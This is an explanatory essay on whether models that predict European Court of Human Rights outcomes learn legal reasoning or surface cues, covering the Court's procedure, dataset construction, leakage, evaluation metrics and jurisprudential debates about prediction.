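# Do language models learn normative legal reasoning or surface cues when predicting human rights cases?

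## How the Court decides a case and how its judgments become training data

Since 2016, researchers have trained computer models to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, and these models are often right about 80 percent of the time. Researchers disagree about whether this accuracy comes from something close to a judge's reasoning or from wording that merely tends to go with one outcome.

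The European Court of Human Rights (the Court) in Strasbourg decides whether a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The defendant is always a state. Nearly all complaints come from individuals or organisations, although one state can bring a case against another. The Convention sets out its rights in numbered articles. For example, Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, Article 6 guarantees a fair trial, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. The judges decide whether the state violated each article in dispute.

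### From application to judgment

A case starts with an application form, which gives only the applicant's side. The European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) require the applicant to state the facts, the alleged violations and why the complaint is admissible, in enough detail for the Court to understand what the case is about from the form alone. The applicant may append up to 20 pages.

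A complaint must meet certain conditions to be admissible. For example, the applicant must first have tried the available domestic remedies and then applied in time. The Court can also reject a complaint that is plainly without substance. Most applications fail at this stage. If the applicant's own papers show that the complaint is inadmissible, a single judge can dismiss it with a short statement of reasons, and that decision is final. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2020 the Court dismissed 37,289 applications on admissibility grounds, while its Chambers and Grand Chamber decided 762 cases covering 1,901 applications.

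An inadmissible case is a complaint that the Court dismisses at the entry stage, without a full judgment on whether the state violated a right. The state may still have behaved badly. For example, if guards beat a prisoner and the prisoner applies to the Court a year after the deadline, the case is inadmissible.

A complaint that gets past the single judge goes to a Committee of three judges or a Chamber of seven. Committees mostly handle cases that raise questions the Court has already settled in many similar cases, and they must decide unanimously. One judge, the judge rapporteur, examines the file, can ask the parties for documents, and writes reports and drafts for the other judges. The Chamber may still find the complaint inadmissible. Otherwise it can notify the government concerned and invite a written reply.

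That notice matters for the research because it produces a public document, called a communicated case, before the result is known. The document contains the Court's summary of the pending complaint and its questions to the state. In a Hungarian case communicated in June 2014, the Court asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment in breach of Article 3. The question shows how the Court characterises the complaint but doesn't establish how it will rule. Medvedeva and colleagues estimate that the Court communicates 15 to 20 percent of applications, often years before it decides them. The Court may skip this step for repetitive cases.

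The government then submits its observations and the applicant responds. Some cases end in a settlement, and the Court strikes them off its list without ruling on the alleged violation. In the rest, the Chamber can deal with admissibility and merits in a single judgment. Either party then has three months to ask for a referral to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, but a panel accepts only cases that raise a serious question about the Convention or an issue of general importance. Many Chamber judgments are therefore the final decision in the case.

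### What a judgment contains, and who writes the facts

A judgment follows a fixed structure. The procedure section records who brought the case, who represented the parties and how the case moved through the Court. The facts section describes what happened to the applicant, including what the national courts did about it. The next section sets out the relevant law, mainly the national statutes and case law that bear on the dispute. In the Court's legal assessment, the judges summarise what each party argued, interpret the Convention and apply it. The operative provisions at the end give the outcome for each article, and judges who disagree may attach a separate opinion.

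Most models take the facts section of a judgment as input. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) reprints this section from *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a judgment of April 2025. Short numbered paragraphs give the applicant's year of birth, his prison and his lawyer. They then explain that the prison withheld a letter from his sister because of the thirty-one pages of internet printouts enclosed with it. A judge ruled in his favour on that letter, but he lost over another letter, from his wife, and the Constitutional Court dismissed his complaints in 2020. Much of the section reports what national judges decided and on what grounds, so a model given "only the facts" is also given several earlier legal opinions about them.

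The Court's permanent staff, the Registry, helps draft its judgments. A chapter on the Court in *Legitimacy of Unseen Actors in International Adjudication* mentions employees who began their careers drafting judgments in longhand. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff draft the facts section while the case is going on, and that the text becomes final only after the judges have determined the outcome. Although the section does not state the result, the people who finish it can know the result and can choose and order the facts to fit it.

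This need not involve bad faith. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that facts emerge during litigation, as each side answers the other's account, witnesses change theirs, and a court keeps only what bears on the legal rules it considers relevant. The summary in a communicated case rests on the applicant's version of events, while the judgment is written after the government has also given its account. The two texts therefore describe the same events differently, which can affect a model's score.

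### Legal reasoning under Article 10

The first paragraph of Article 10 gives everyone the right to freedom of expression. The second allows states to restrict it, provided that the restriction is "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed purposes, among them national security, the prevention of crime, and the protection of other people's reputation. The Court works through this in four steps:

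1. Was there an interference with the applicant's expression? If not, there is no violation.
2. Did law prescribe the interference? It needs a basis in national law, clear enough that people can foresee what will happen to them. Without one, there is a violation and the analysis can stop.
3. Did the interference have a legitimate aim, meaning one of the listed purposes? If not, there is a violation.
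4. Was it necessary in a democratic society? The judges ask whether there was a pressing social need, whether a milder measure would have done, and whether the national authorities gave relevant and sufficient reasons. If the interference was necessary, there is no violation. If it was not, there is.

The Court does most of its weighing in the fourth step, when it asks whether the aim of a restriction justifies the restriction. Lawyers call this test proportionality.

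In an invented case, the editor of a small-town weekly prints a story saying that the mayor gave a road contract to a cousin's firm. The mayor sues. A national court finds the story defamatory, orders the editor to pay €15,000, most of what the paper earns in a year, and forbids the paper to mention the contract for two years. The editor loses every appeal and applies to the Court in Strasbourg.

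The payment and the ban are both plainly interferences. Both have a basis in law, because the civil code's section on defamation allows them. The national courts have applied that section the same way for decades, so the editor could have foreseen both measures. If national law had not allowed courts to ban future articles, the ban would have failed at this step. The purpose of both measures is to protect the mayor's reputation, which is one of the permitted aims.

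The remaining question is whether the interference was necessary. The story concerned public money, and an elected politician has to tolerate more criticism than a private person. The editor had a copy of the contract and an extract from the company register naming the cousin as owner, but the national court declined to look at either. If the story had contained an error, a printed correction would have protected the mayor with far less burden on the editor. The interference was therefore not necessary, and the state violated Article 10.

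In a version of the case with a few facts changed, the editor had no documents and invented the cousin. The national court checked this with some care, then ordered a correction and a payment of €200. The first three steps give the same results as before, but the fourth gives the opposite result. Yet the two facts sections would share nearly all their vocabulary: the mayor, the weekly, the contract, the cousin, the defamation suit, the lost appeals.

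Normative legal reasoning means reaching a decision by interpreting a legal standard, applying it to the facts and weighing the interests it protects, so that the reasons justify the result. Someone who says "violation" because newspapers tend to win in Strasbourg gets the first version of the editor's case right, but can't give the mayor a reason that justifies the result.

A surface cue is a feature of the text that correlates with the outcome but gives no legal reason for it. The name of the respondent state is one example. As Santosh and colleagues explain, applicants claim certain violations more often against a small number of governments, so the state's name is statistically related to the result, but no judge may decide a case on that basis. The length of the facts section is another example, because a complaint that the Court dismisses early needs a shorter description.

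The same paper says that deciding a case ordinarily involves settling the evidence, finding the relevant rules, applying them, and balancing legal and societal values. It says that predicting an outcome from a statement of facts effectively skips this process. That is a fair description of the task, in which a model receives text and outputs a label, but it does not establish what a trained model computes to produce the label.

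### From judgments to a dataset

Researchers take case texts from HUDOC, the Court's public database. The Rules of Court exempt single-judge decisions from publication there, so most failed complaints never reach a dataset. Models therefore learn from the unusual minority of complaints that went beyond a single judge.

To build a dataset from that minority, researchers use a script to download the judgments and extract the facts section and the conclusion. The facts become the model's input, and the conclusion becomes the label, usually "violation" or "no violation". Researchers leave out the Court's legal assessment because it would reveal the answer. They then train the model on most of the cases and test it on the rest.

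Turning the Court's judgments into labels involves several choices. Medvedeva and colleagues assigned the label "violation" whenever the Court had found a breach of at least one article, so an applicant who alleged three breaches and won on one got the same label as one who won on all three. They also had to decide how to handle applications that the Court had merged or split. They counted cases that were inadmissible on the merits as "no violation", reasoning that these were clearer losses. That is defensible for complaints without substance, but including complaints that failed on formal grounds produces labelling errors.

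The text given to the model also varies. *Discovering significant topics from legal decisions with selective inference* uses the procedure, the circumstances of the case and the relevant law, whereas other datasets contain only the facts section. Some cases are too long for the model. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) used a model that accepts 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. About 85 percent of the Chamber cases in their training data fitted, but only 46 percent of the Grand Chamber cases did. They shortened the rest by keeping the beginning and the end, which could remove a decisive fact from the middle.

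Their paper also gives reason to doubt the labels. Of the Article 6 cases they collected, 5,902 came from Chambers and 191 from the Grand Chamber, which sometimes overturns Chamber judgments. Nobody knows how the Grand Chamber would have decided the thousands of cases it never heard. Treating a Chamber's judgment as correct is reasonable, since the judgment binds the state unless the Grand Chamber changes it, but the label still reflects the decision of seven particular judges.

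A model can predict which articles the applicant *alleged* the state had violated, or which articles the Court *found* it had violated. In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) call the alleged violations claims and the violations found positive outcomes. In the editor's case, a model could predict the Article 10 allegation from the words "newspaper" and "defamation" without assessing who should win. Santosh and colleagues liken this to topic classification.

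They use LexGLUE, a benchmark that includes some 11,000 of the Court's cases covering ten articles, and note that for a few common articles, the Court very often finds a violation when one is alleged. A model that has learned to recognise the topic can therefore also do well at predicting violations. To separate the two abilities, they also give the model the list of alleged articles and ask it to predict only which of them the Court found violated. This is closer to the judges' position, since judges know what the applicant has alleged.

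Researchers have used three kinds of model. A word-count classifier counts each word or short phrase in a text and learns a weight for each, so that some phrases make a prediction of "violation" more likely and others make it less likely. A BERT-type classifier, named after a language model that Google released in 2018, is a neural network that represents each word based on the words around it. It first learns general patterns of language from a large body of text, and researchers then train it further to output a label. A large language model that writes answers, such as GPT-5.4, which Raina and colleagues tested, takes the facts and written instructions and produces a decision and a legal assessment in prose.

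### Three tasks under one name

In machine learning, "prediction" covers any output for an input the model has not seen before, even a case decided decades ago. Lawyers use the word for future outcomes. Medvedeva and McBride note that a lawyer can find the outcome of a decided case by reading the judgment.

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) divides the field into three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the result in the full text of a judgment, where the judges have stated it. This is useful for compiling statistics, but it is not what a lawyer would call prediction. Outcome classification, which the paper calls outcome-based judgement categorisation, means assigning an outcome to a case from text written after the decision or finalised with it. Outcome forecasting means predicting an outcome from text that existed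 before the decision.

In the editor's case, a classifier would be given the facts section of the judgment, while a forecaster would have only something like the communicated case. The task depends on which texts the model is given, not on the dates of the cases. Training a model on judgments up to 2013 and testing it on later ones is still classification if the test texts come from the later judgments. Medvedeva and colleagues say this about some of their own earlier work.

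The distinction matters because of leakage, which is information in a model's input that reveals the outcome and would not have been available before the decision. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the UK Employment Tribunal. Some state the outcome outright, such as that a claim "succeeds" or "fails". Others only suggest it through tone, such as a remark that the tribunal did not accept certain evidence, or that a party "failed to establish" an allegation. The paper treats reliance on such phrases as a form of shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by exploiting correlations that have no causal or conceptual connection with the task.

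Leakage and surface cues overlap but are not the same. The respondent state's name is a surface cue, but using it is not leakage because it appears on the original application form. Now suppose the facts section in the editor's case includes a finding, made during the Strasbourg proceedings, that the contract was genuine. That is an excellent legal reason for finding a violation, but a forecaster could not have had it. A model could therefore be free of leakage and still rely on cues with no legal meaning, or attend to exactly the right facts and still be useless for forecasting.

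### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of cases for which the model gives the right label. It can be high even for a model that ignores the facts, if most cases have the same outcome. The Court found a violation in 77 percent of the recent Article 10 cases that Raina and colleagues evaluated, so a program that always outputs "violation" would have an accuracy of 77 percent on those cases.

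Precision and recall look at one label at a time. Precision is the share of the model's "violation" answers that are correct; recall is the share of the actual violations that the model catches. For the program that always says "violation", precision is 77 out of 100, or 0.77, and recall is 77 out of 77, or 1. The F1 score combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

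The F1 score for the "violation" label is 0.87. The program never answers "no violation", so it identifies none of the 23 cases with that outcome and scores 0 for that label. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the labels, here (0.87 + 0) / 2, or about 0.44. Always guessing the most common outcome scores poorly on this measure because each label counts equally, however rare it is.

A second, hypothetical classifier gets 62 of the 77 violations and 15 of the 23 non-violations right, and makes the same number of mistakes overall.

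| | Always "violation" | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Violations correctly labelled (of 77) | 77 | 62 |
| Non-violations correctly labelled (of 23) | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| F1 for "violation" | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| F1 for "no violation" | 0 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Only the second classifier can distinguish the two kinds of case at all, and accuracy does not reflect this difference. Real experiments also produce lopsided results like the first classifier's. When Valvoda and colleagues used a simple BERT-type model to predict both successful and failed claims, its F1 score was 75 out of 100 on the successful claims and 10 on the failed ones.

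Any reported accuracy therefore has to be compared with the share of violations in the test cases. Among the Chamber cases that Steging and Zbiegień collected, the Court found a violation in 87 percent of those from before 2015 and in 70 percent of those from 2015 onwards. Compared with always predicting a violation, an accuracy of 80 percent would be seven percentage points worse on the older cases, ten points better on the newer ones, and thirty points better on a test set with equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

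## Two readings of the high accuracy scores

Several models score much higher than they would by always guessing the most common outcome, and researchers have explained this in two ways. The legal-pattern reading is that the models learn how the Court tends to treat certain kinds of facts, such as police beatings or unenforced national judgments. A lawyer would recognise many of these tendencies. The hindsight reading is that the models mostly pick up traces of the judges' decision in text that was finalised after they had made it. The dispute began with a 2016 paper, and the early evidence on both sides comes from models that are now obsolete.

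### The legal-pattern reading

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained a classifier on 584 cases from the Court's database. Of these, 250 concerned Article 3, 80 concerned Article 6, and 254 concerned Article 8, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. The Court had found a violation in half of the cases on each article, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

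Their classifier was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two outcomes as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. For each article, they counted how often the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words occurred in each case. They also grouped these sequences into 30 "topics", clusters of phrases that tend to appear in the same cases. To test the model, they divided the cases into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

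They ran the test on different parts of the judgment. The most useful part was "the circumstances of the case", the part of the facts section that covers the applicant's story and what the national courts did.

| Input | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Circumstances and topics | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

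Predictions based on the section containing the legal arguments were the least accurate, averaging 62 percent. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case because legal rules often leave the answer open. The rival view, legal formalism, holds that rules and legal reasoning determine the result. The facts seem to matter more than legal reasons if the circumstances section represents the former and the legal section the latter.

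The paper itself gives several reasons for caution. The Court writes the circumstances, so they are not a neutral record. Cases that reach a judgment may be the ones that the legal rules did not settle, which would make any court look realist. And for 360 of the 584 cases, the data contained no legal section for the classifier to use.

The topics are better evidence for the legal-pattern reading, because one can check them against what lawyers know. Topics about long prison sentences pointed towards no violation of Article 3, and topics about a state's choices in social policy pointed towards no violation of Article 8, where the Court gives states a lot of room. Failure to enforce national judgments pointed towards a violation of Article 6. These associations match the case law, and the model learned them without a lawyer's help. But one topic about people's deaths was associated with no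 violation of Article 3 only because the main complaint in those cases concerned the right to life under Article 2, and the Court rarely went on to examine Article 3 separately. The model labelled these cases correctly, but reading the association as a legal rule would lead to the false conclusion that killing people is not inhuman treatment.

In *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), a news report on the study, Aletras said that lawyers and judges might find the method useful for "rapidly identifying patterns in cases that lead to certain outcomes". "Lead to" implies causation, which the study could not show. A later, more careful presentation of the work on the Council of Europe's website lists among the limitations that such models learn correlations and existing biases in the data, not causality, and that they do not understand meaning. The legal-pattern reading does not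 require models to understand meaning, only that the correlations depend on facts that matter in law.

### Larger datasets and later cases

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, tried the same kind of classifier on nine articles. For Articles 3, 6 and 8, they had 1,942 cases instead of 584. They removed the legal section and again used equal numbers of violations and non-violations. Accuracy averaged 75 percent, ranging from 61 percent on Article 10 to 83 percent on Articles 11 and 13. They suggest that accuracy was low on Article 10, which covers freedom of expression, because its cases are so varied.

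Among the phrases with the largest weights for Article 2, mentions of the Chechen Republic counted towards a violation and mentions of Bosnia and Herzegovina against one. Fragments such as "in case no" also carried weight, although they have no legal meaning.

These scores come from mixing cases from all years. The 2016 study had the same weakness, as *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) points out, since a random split lets a model learn from cases later than the ones it has to label. When Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling trained on cases up to 2013 and tested on later ones, average accuracy for Articles 3, 6 and 8 was 68 percent for 2014–2015 and 66 percent for 2016–2017. Training on the same number of cases from mixed years gave 76 percent, so a shortage of training data does not explain the drop. With a ten-year gap between training and test cases, accuracy was 58 percent. On Article 8 it was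 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing, although that test had only 56 cases and the training set had also shrunk by more than half.

Their explanation is that society and the law had changed. That fits the legal-pattern reading reasonably well, since a lawyer who stopped reading judgments in 2005 would also make more mistakes in 2016. But drafting habits change too, so a model that had learned one decade's phrasing would also lose accuracy in the next.

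In their last experiment, the researchers gave the model only the judges' surnames, and its predictions were right 65 percent of the time on average. They concluded that the composition of the Chamber influences the decision to a large extent. This does not follow, because the judge elected for the respondent state always sits on the case and judges come and go, so the surnames also carry information about the state and the period. Accuracy was 15 percentage points better than guessing with the surnames and 25 points better with text from the procedure and facts sections.

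Neural networks then raised the scores. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) collected about 11,500 cases, trained models on those up to 2013, and tested them on 2,998 cases from 2014 to 2018, of which 66 percent were violations. A standard BERT model reads at most 512 word pieces, but the facts in the test cases averaged about 2,600 words. The paper's "hierarchical" model therefore used BERT to read each paragraph of the facts separately and a second layer to combine the results. It reached a macro-F1 of 82.0 out of 100, compared with 71.8 for the support vector machine and 39.7 for always answering "violation". However, the dataset contains formulaic wording and mislabelled cases, so the score overstates how well the model performs.

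Chalkidis and colleagues also made an early attempt to remove a cue by replacing names of people, places and organisations with tags such as "LOCATION", then training and testing the models again. The hierarchical model lost about two points and the support vector machine about one. Most of the models' accuracy therefore did not depend on names. This favours the legal-pattern reading, although the retrained models could have learned other cues instead.

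Chalkidis and colleagues also examined another of their networks through its attention scores, which indicate how much weight the network gives to each word and paragraph. In a case where police officers had beaten a man for several hours, the network gave high weight to "concussion" and "bruises", but also to "Kharkiv", the city where it happened. But they wrote that their models give no justification for their answers and that attention scores are far from anything a lawyer could trust.

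O'Sullivan and Beel (2019) reported a less favorable result in the same year. In *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions made by the European Court of Human Rights*, they built models for 12 articles of the Convention and tested them on what they considered the first realistic test set. The models were right 68.83 percent of the time, while always guessing the most common past outcome was right 86.68 percent of the time. The models may still have learned something, because a classifier can be less accurate than that guess and still distinguish violations from non-violations better than chance.

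Later researchers tried to make the task more like a lawyer's work. Courts decide cases partly by comparing them with earlier ones, so Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights Cases*, gave a model access to precedents. A search component looks for earlier cases with similar facts. To train it, they needed a measure of how alike two cases are, and they used the overlap between the articles that the applicants had alleged:

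$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of articles alleged in both cases}}{\text{number of articles alleged in either case}}$$

If one applicant alleges breaches of Articles 3 and 13 and another alleges breaches of Articles 3 and 6, the overlap is 1/3. The main model then combines its own representation of the new case with the outcomes of the retrieved cases, giving more weight to the cases it treats as closest.

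This raised macro-F1 from 64.18 to 69.12 on the task of identifying which articles the Court found violated. It also raised a stricter score, which for each article counts only cases where the applicant alleged a breach of it, from 62.02 to 67.79. The gains were largest for rarer articles. The stricter score matters more here because a model cannot raise it just by recognising what a case is about.

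Still, the model makes only limited use of precedents. It is given the facts and outcomes of earlier cases but not the judges' reasons, which lawyers use to argue that a precedent does or doesn't apply. The two versions of the editor's case both allege a breach of Article 10, so the training measure gives them the maximum overlap of 1 even though they should have different outcomes. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the reasoning may limit the model's performance and that the task is retrospective classification.

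### The hindsight reading

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) had made that point central to a long attack on the 2016 study in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*. They wrote that the model "predicted" decisions from text that the Court released with those decisions. They compared this to predicting whether a judge ate cereal for breakfast yesterday from a nutritional analysis of the food on the judge's plate.

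Aletras and colleagues anticipated the objection. They had no access to applications or briefs, so they used judgments instead, and they accepted that the Court might shape the facts to fit the result. They gave three reasons to think this effect was small. The Court has limited powers to investigate and mostly takes its facts from national judgments. It has to appear impartial, so it is unlikely to leave out crucial events. And the parties usually dispute what the facts mean in law rather than the facts as the judgment states them.

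Pasquale and Cashwell did not find this reassuring. They argue that a court that cannot openly admit to bias has to avoid the transparency that would help a researcher working only from the text. A forecaster needs to know how each side described events before the Court wrote its own version, and the parties' later acceptance of that version does not help. Almost any judge writing an opinion knows which facts support the result, and can emphasize those and pass over the rest. In the editor's case, a judgment for the editor would surely mention the copy of the contract, while a judgment for the state might give it half a sentence.

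Aletras and colleagues assumed that the facts in a judgment resemble those in an application closely enough to stand in for them, but said that this needed more evidence. Pasquale and Cashwell had good reasons to doubt the assumption, but neither side had measured how much any difference affected the accuracy scores.

They also warn that with enough phrases and computing power, some correlations will appear by accident, as between margarine consumption and the divorce rate in Maine. The 2016 test offers some protection against this because it scored the model on cases left out of training, and an accidental correlation in one set of cases will usually fail in another. But a correlation produced by a stable drafting habit would pass the same test. If the Court tends to describe complaints it rejects in a particular way, that pattern will hold throughout the dataset, and the model will predict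 correctly for a reason unrelated to the law.

They also complain that the dataset left out inadmissible cases, in which legal rules often decide the matter no matter how moving the facts are. The dataset did leave out the thousands of cases that single judges dismiss, but Aletras and colleagues included some other inadmissible cases and labelled them as non-violations. A model may therefore learn to tell an early dismissal from a full judgment without learning anything about when a state violates a right.

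Pasquale and Cashwell concede that words such as "burial" and "attack" are sensible signs of a violation, but they see no reason why "result" should be one. They also point out that a highly predictive topic for Article 8 contained the words "son" and "Russian", and they worry that a court using the model to sort its backlog might move cases about sons ahead of cases about daughters. The worry has some basis, because Aletras and colleagues had suggested giving priority to likely violations.

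They are most convincing on legal realism. They call the finding that facts affect decisions trivial, since a court that ignored the facts would be lawless. Their argument can be taken further. A perfect formalist applies fixed rules to changing facts, so the facts would predict that judge's decisions extremely well. The copy of the contract is a fact, and it helps the editor because the legal test asks whether the national court gave sufficient reasons. Accurate predictions from the circumstances section therefore cannot show which of the two theories is right, even if the Court wrote that section with perfect neutrality.

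Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues later reported in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights* that the 2016 results were too optimistic because of leakage, as the input still contained arguments of the Court that referred to the outcome. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling had already shown what such text can look like. The legal section of *Palau-Martinez v. France* says that the Court "has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14".

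Aletras and colleagues also appear to have made errors in splitting the judgments into sections for their 2016 paper. They attribute the 360 missing legal sections to inadmissible cases, all of them non-violations, but only 292 of the 584 cases were non-violations. At least 68 of the missing sections must therefore belong to cases in which the Court found a violation, and the Court always gives legal reasons when it finds one. If the script failed to spot where the legal section began, some of that text may have stayed attached to the facts. The paper does not give enough detail to tell how much of the 79 percent accuracy depends on this. The larger study reached 77 percent on the same three articles with the legal section removed, so leaked arguments are unlikely to explain most of the score.

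Some researchers changed their minds about the facts section as well. In 2020, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling argued that the facts are available and stay the same for several years before the judgment. A year later, Medvedeva and colleagues wrote that knowing the outcome may influence how the Court describes the facts.

By 2023 the criticism applied to most of the field. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. At least 27 of them dealt with the Strasbourg Court. Only 12 papers, about 7 percent, used data suitable for predicting a decision, and only seven of those used text. Another three might have qualified, but their data were private. The 12 suitable papers reported scores between 56 and 79 percent. Many of the others reported more than 90 percent, including one that claimed 98 percent for the Strasbourg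 Court.

The papers in the survey cover different courts and use different measures, so the gap between these scores does not show how much hindsight raises them. A direct comparison on Strasbourg cases is better evidence. The same type of model had an F1 score of 0.92 on facts from final judgments and 0.64 on facts from before the decision. Using only data from before the decision does not guarantee that a model's predictions rest on legal grounds, either. The model that scored 79 percent on asylum decisions was not given the judgments in advance, but its inputs included news trends and the weather, which is not a reason to refuse someone asylum.

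### What each reading predicts

The two readings imply different results if researchers remove cues that have no legal meaning, such as stock phrases that mostly appear in one kind of decision. The score should hardly change if the model relies on legally relevant facts, since those are still there, but it should drop sharply if the model relies on traces of the decision. A small drop is harder to interpret, because researchers can only remove the cues they have thought of.

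If the hindsight reading is right, the model's accuracy should fall sharply when it is given only documents written before the decision. Accuracy should also fall, though by less, if the legal-pattern reading is right, because a communicated case rests on the applicant's account, and even an excellent lawyer would make more mistakes without hearing from the government. To decide between the two readings, we would need to know how well lawyers do with the same documents.

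Lawyers can also inspect the passages on which a model's answer depends. They should mostly find the facts they would have cited themselves, such as the bruises and the medical report, if the legal-pattern reading is right, and procedural formulas, place names and turns of phrase if the hindsight reading is right. Agreement between the model and the lawyers would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can give weight to the word "concussion" without having learned that the police are not allowed to cause one.

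## The view that predicting outcomes cannot test legal reasoning

Better experiments could in principle settle the dispute between the legal-pattern reading and the hindsight reading. A third position is that no experiment in predicting outcomes can show whether a model reasons legally, because predicting a decision and reaching one are different activities. On this view, even a model that correctly forecast every judgment using only documents written beforehand might not be reasoning legally.

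The argument has three premises:

1. A judge decides a case on legal grounds, whereas a predictor estimates what the judge will decide.
2. A predictor can succeed without using the legal grounds.
3. A test score shows only how often the predicted outcomes match the real ones, so it cannot separate predictors that use the legal grounds from those that don't.

If all three are true, no score shows that a model reasons legally. But each is open to objection. Some lawyers have thought that law is simply a prediction of what courts will do. Shortcuts might stop raising a model's accuracy long before it is right in nearly every case. And researchers can choose test cases on which only a predictor that uses the legal grounds will score well.

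### Holmes and Hart on prediction

Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that people pay lawyers to find out when the state will use its power against them. He defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked his audience to look at the law as a bad man would. Such a man doesn't care about ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of prison. Telling him he has a legal duty means predicting that a court will make him suffer if he breaks it. If Holmes is right, a perfect forecaster knows all of the law.

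But Holmes had in mind a demanding kind of prediction, one that covers what a court would do if the facts were different. He said that a lawyer leaves out that a client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the court would act the same way whatever the client had worn. If people in white hats happened to win most of their cases, a classifier trained on those cases would give weight to hats and would often be right, but Holmes's lawyer would still not mention the hat. The respondent state's name is like the hat, so a model that relies on such surface cues falls short even by Holmes's standard.

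The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to theories of this kind in *The Concept of Law* (1961). As John Finnis explains, Hart argued that a judge who punishes an offender takes the rule as a guide and the offender's breach of it as the reason for the punishment. The judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision". A judge in the editor's case who tried to predict their own ruling would have no basis for a prediction until they had considered whether the restriction was necessary. They could instead predict how the other six members of the Chamber would rule, but if all seven did this, nobody would be deciding the case.

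Hart distinguished between two points of view on a rule. People take the internal point of view when they accept the rule as a standard for guiding their own conduct and criticising those who break it, whether or not they think it is morally good. People who take the external point of view only observe how others behave and predict what will happen to those who deviate. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of the same book, Hart used traffic lights to show what a purely external description leaves out. An observer who has watched a junction for long enough can say that the traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. The observer could predict the traffic perfectly without mentioning that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop.

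Hart is right about judges, and Holmes could have agreed. Holmes was describing what clients want from lawyers. He thought judges weigh competing policies, often without realising it, and then present their decision as a matter of logic. So deciding is a different activity from predicting, as the first premise states. But a predictor can use the judge's reasons. Medvedeva and McBride point out that lawyers rarely tell a client simply that they will win or lose. Lawyers warn that the court may not accept the client's account of the facts, or that it could interpret the law differently. A lawyer advising the editor would probably work through the same four steps as the Court, and a model might do something similar.

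### What a prediction could tell a judge

*On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) applies the distinction to the proposal that judges consult a predictor to make their decisions more consistent. The proposal depends on the assumption that an accurate predictor gives the normal decision for a case, so that a judge should depart from it only in special circumstances.

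Suppose a program's "violation" predictions were right 80 percent of the time in testing. To apply this figure to future cases, you have to assume that judges will keep deciding on the same grounds, that the mix of cases will stay the same, and that the program got its test cases right for the right reasons. Even then, the figure describes a class of cases, while the judge has a single case and knows much more about it than its predicted outcome. Bex and Prakken compare this to drawing a ball from an urn in which 80 percent of the balls are red and the rest are blue. If that is all you know, red is a good bet. But if the person who filled the urn put the red balls in first and didn't shake it, a ball from the top will probably be blue. A judge who has read the file is like someone who knows how the urn was filled.

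Some programs give a separate probability for each case. Bex and Prakken reply that a program can assign a high probability to the wrong decision. This reply is insufficient, because researchers can check whether predictions given a probability of 90 percent are correct 90 percent of the time. But that check also gives a frequency for a class of cases, and the judge would still know things about the individual case that the program had not used.

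They also reject a comparison with medicine, where doctors sensibly consult software that recognises skin cancer better than they do. The doctor and the software have the same task, and examining the cells under a microscope shows which of them was right. In law, they argue, the judge and the predictor have different tasks, because "correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." If the Court wrongly ruled against the editor, a program that forecast the ruling would still be scored as correct.

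In another paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken concede that their conclusion depends on what courts are for. A bank can rationally use group statistics to decide who gets a loan, because it wants to limit its losses over many customers, even if this is unfair to some of them. Similarly, if judges made fewer mistakes by always following a program, a legal system whose main aim was a low overall error rate would have good reason to tell them to do so. But Bex and Prakken think that most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case. Measuring the error rate would also require a way to identify wrong decisions without relying on what courts decided.

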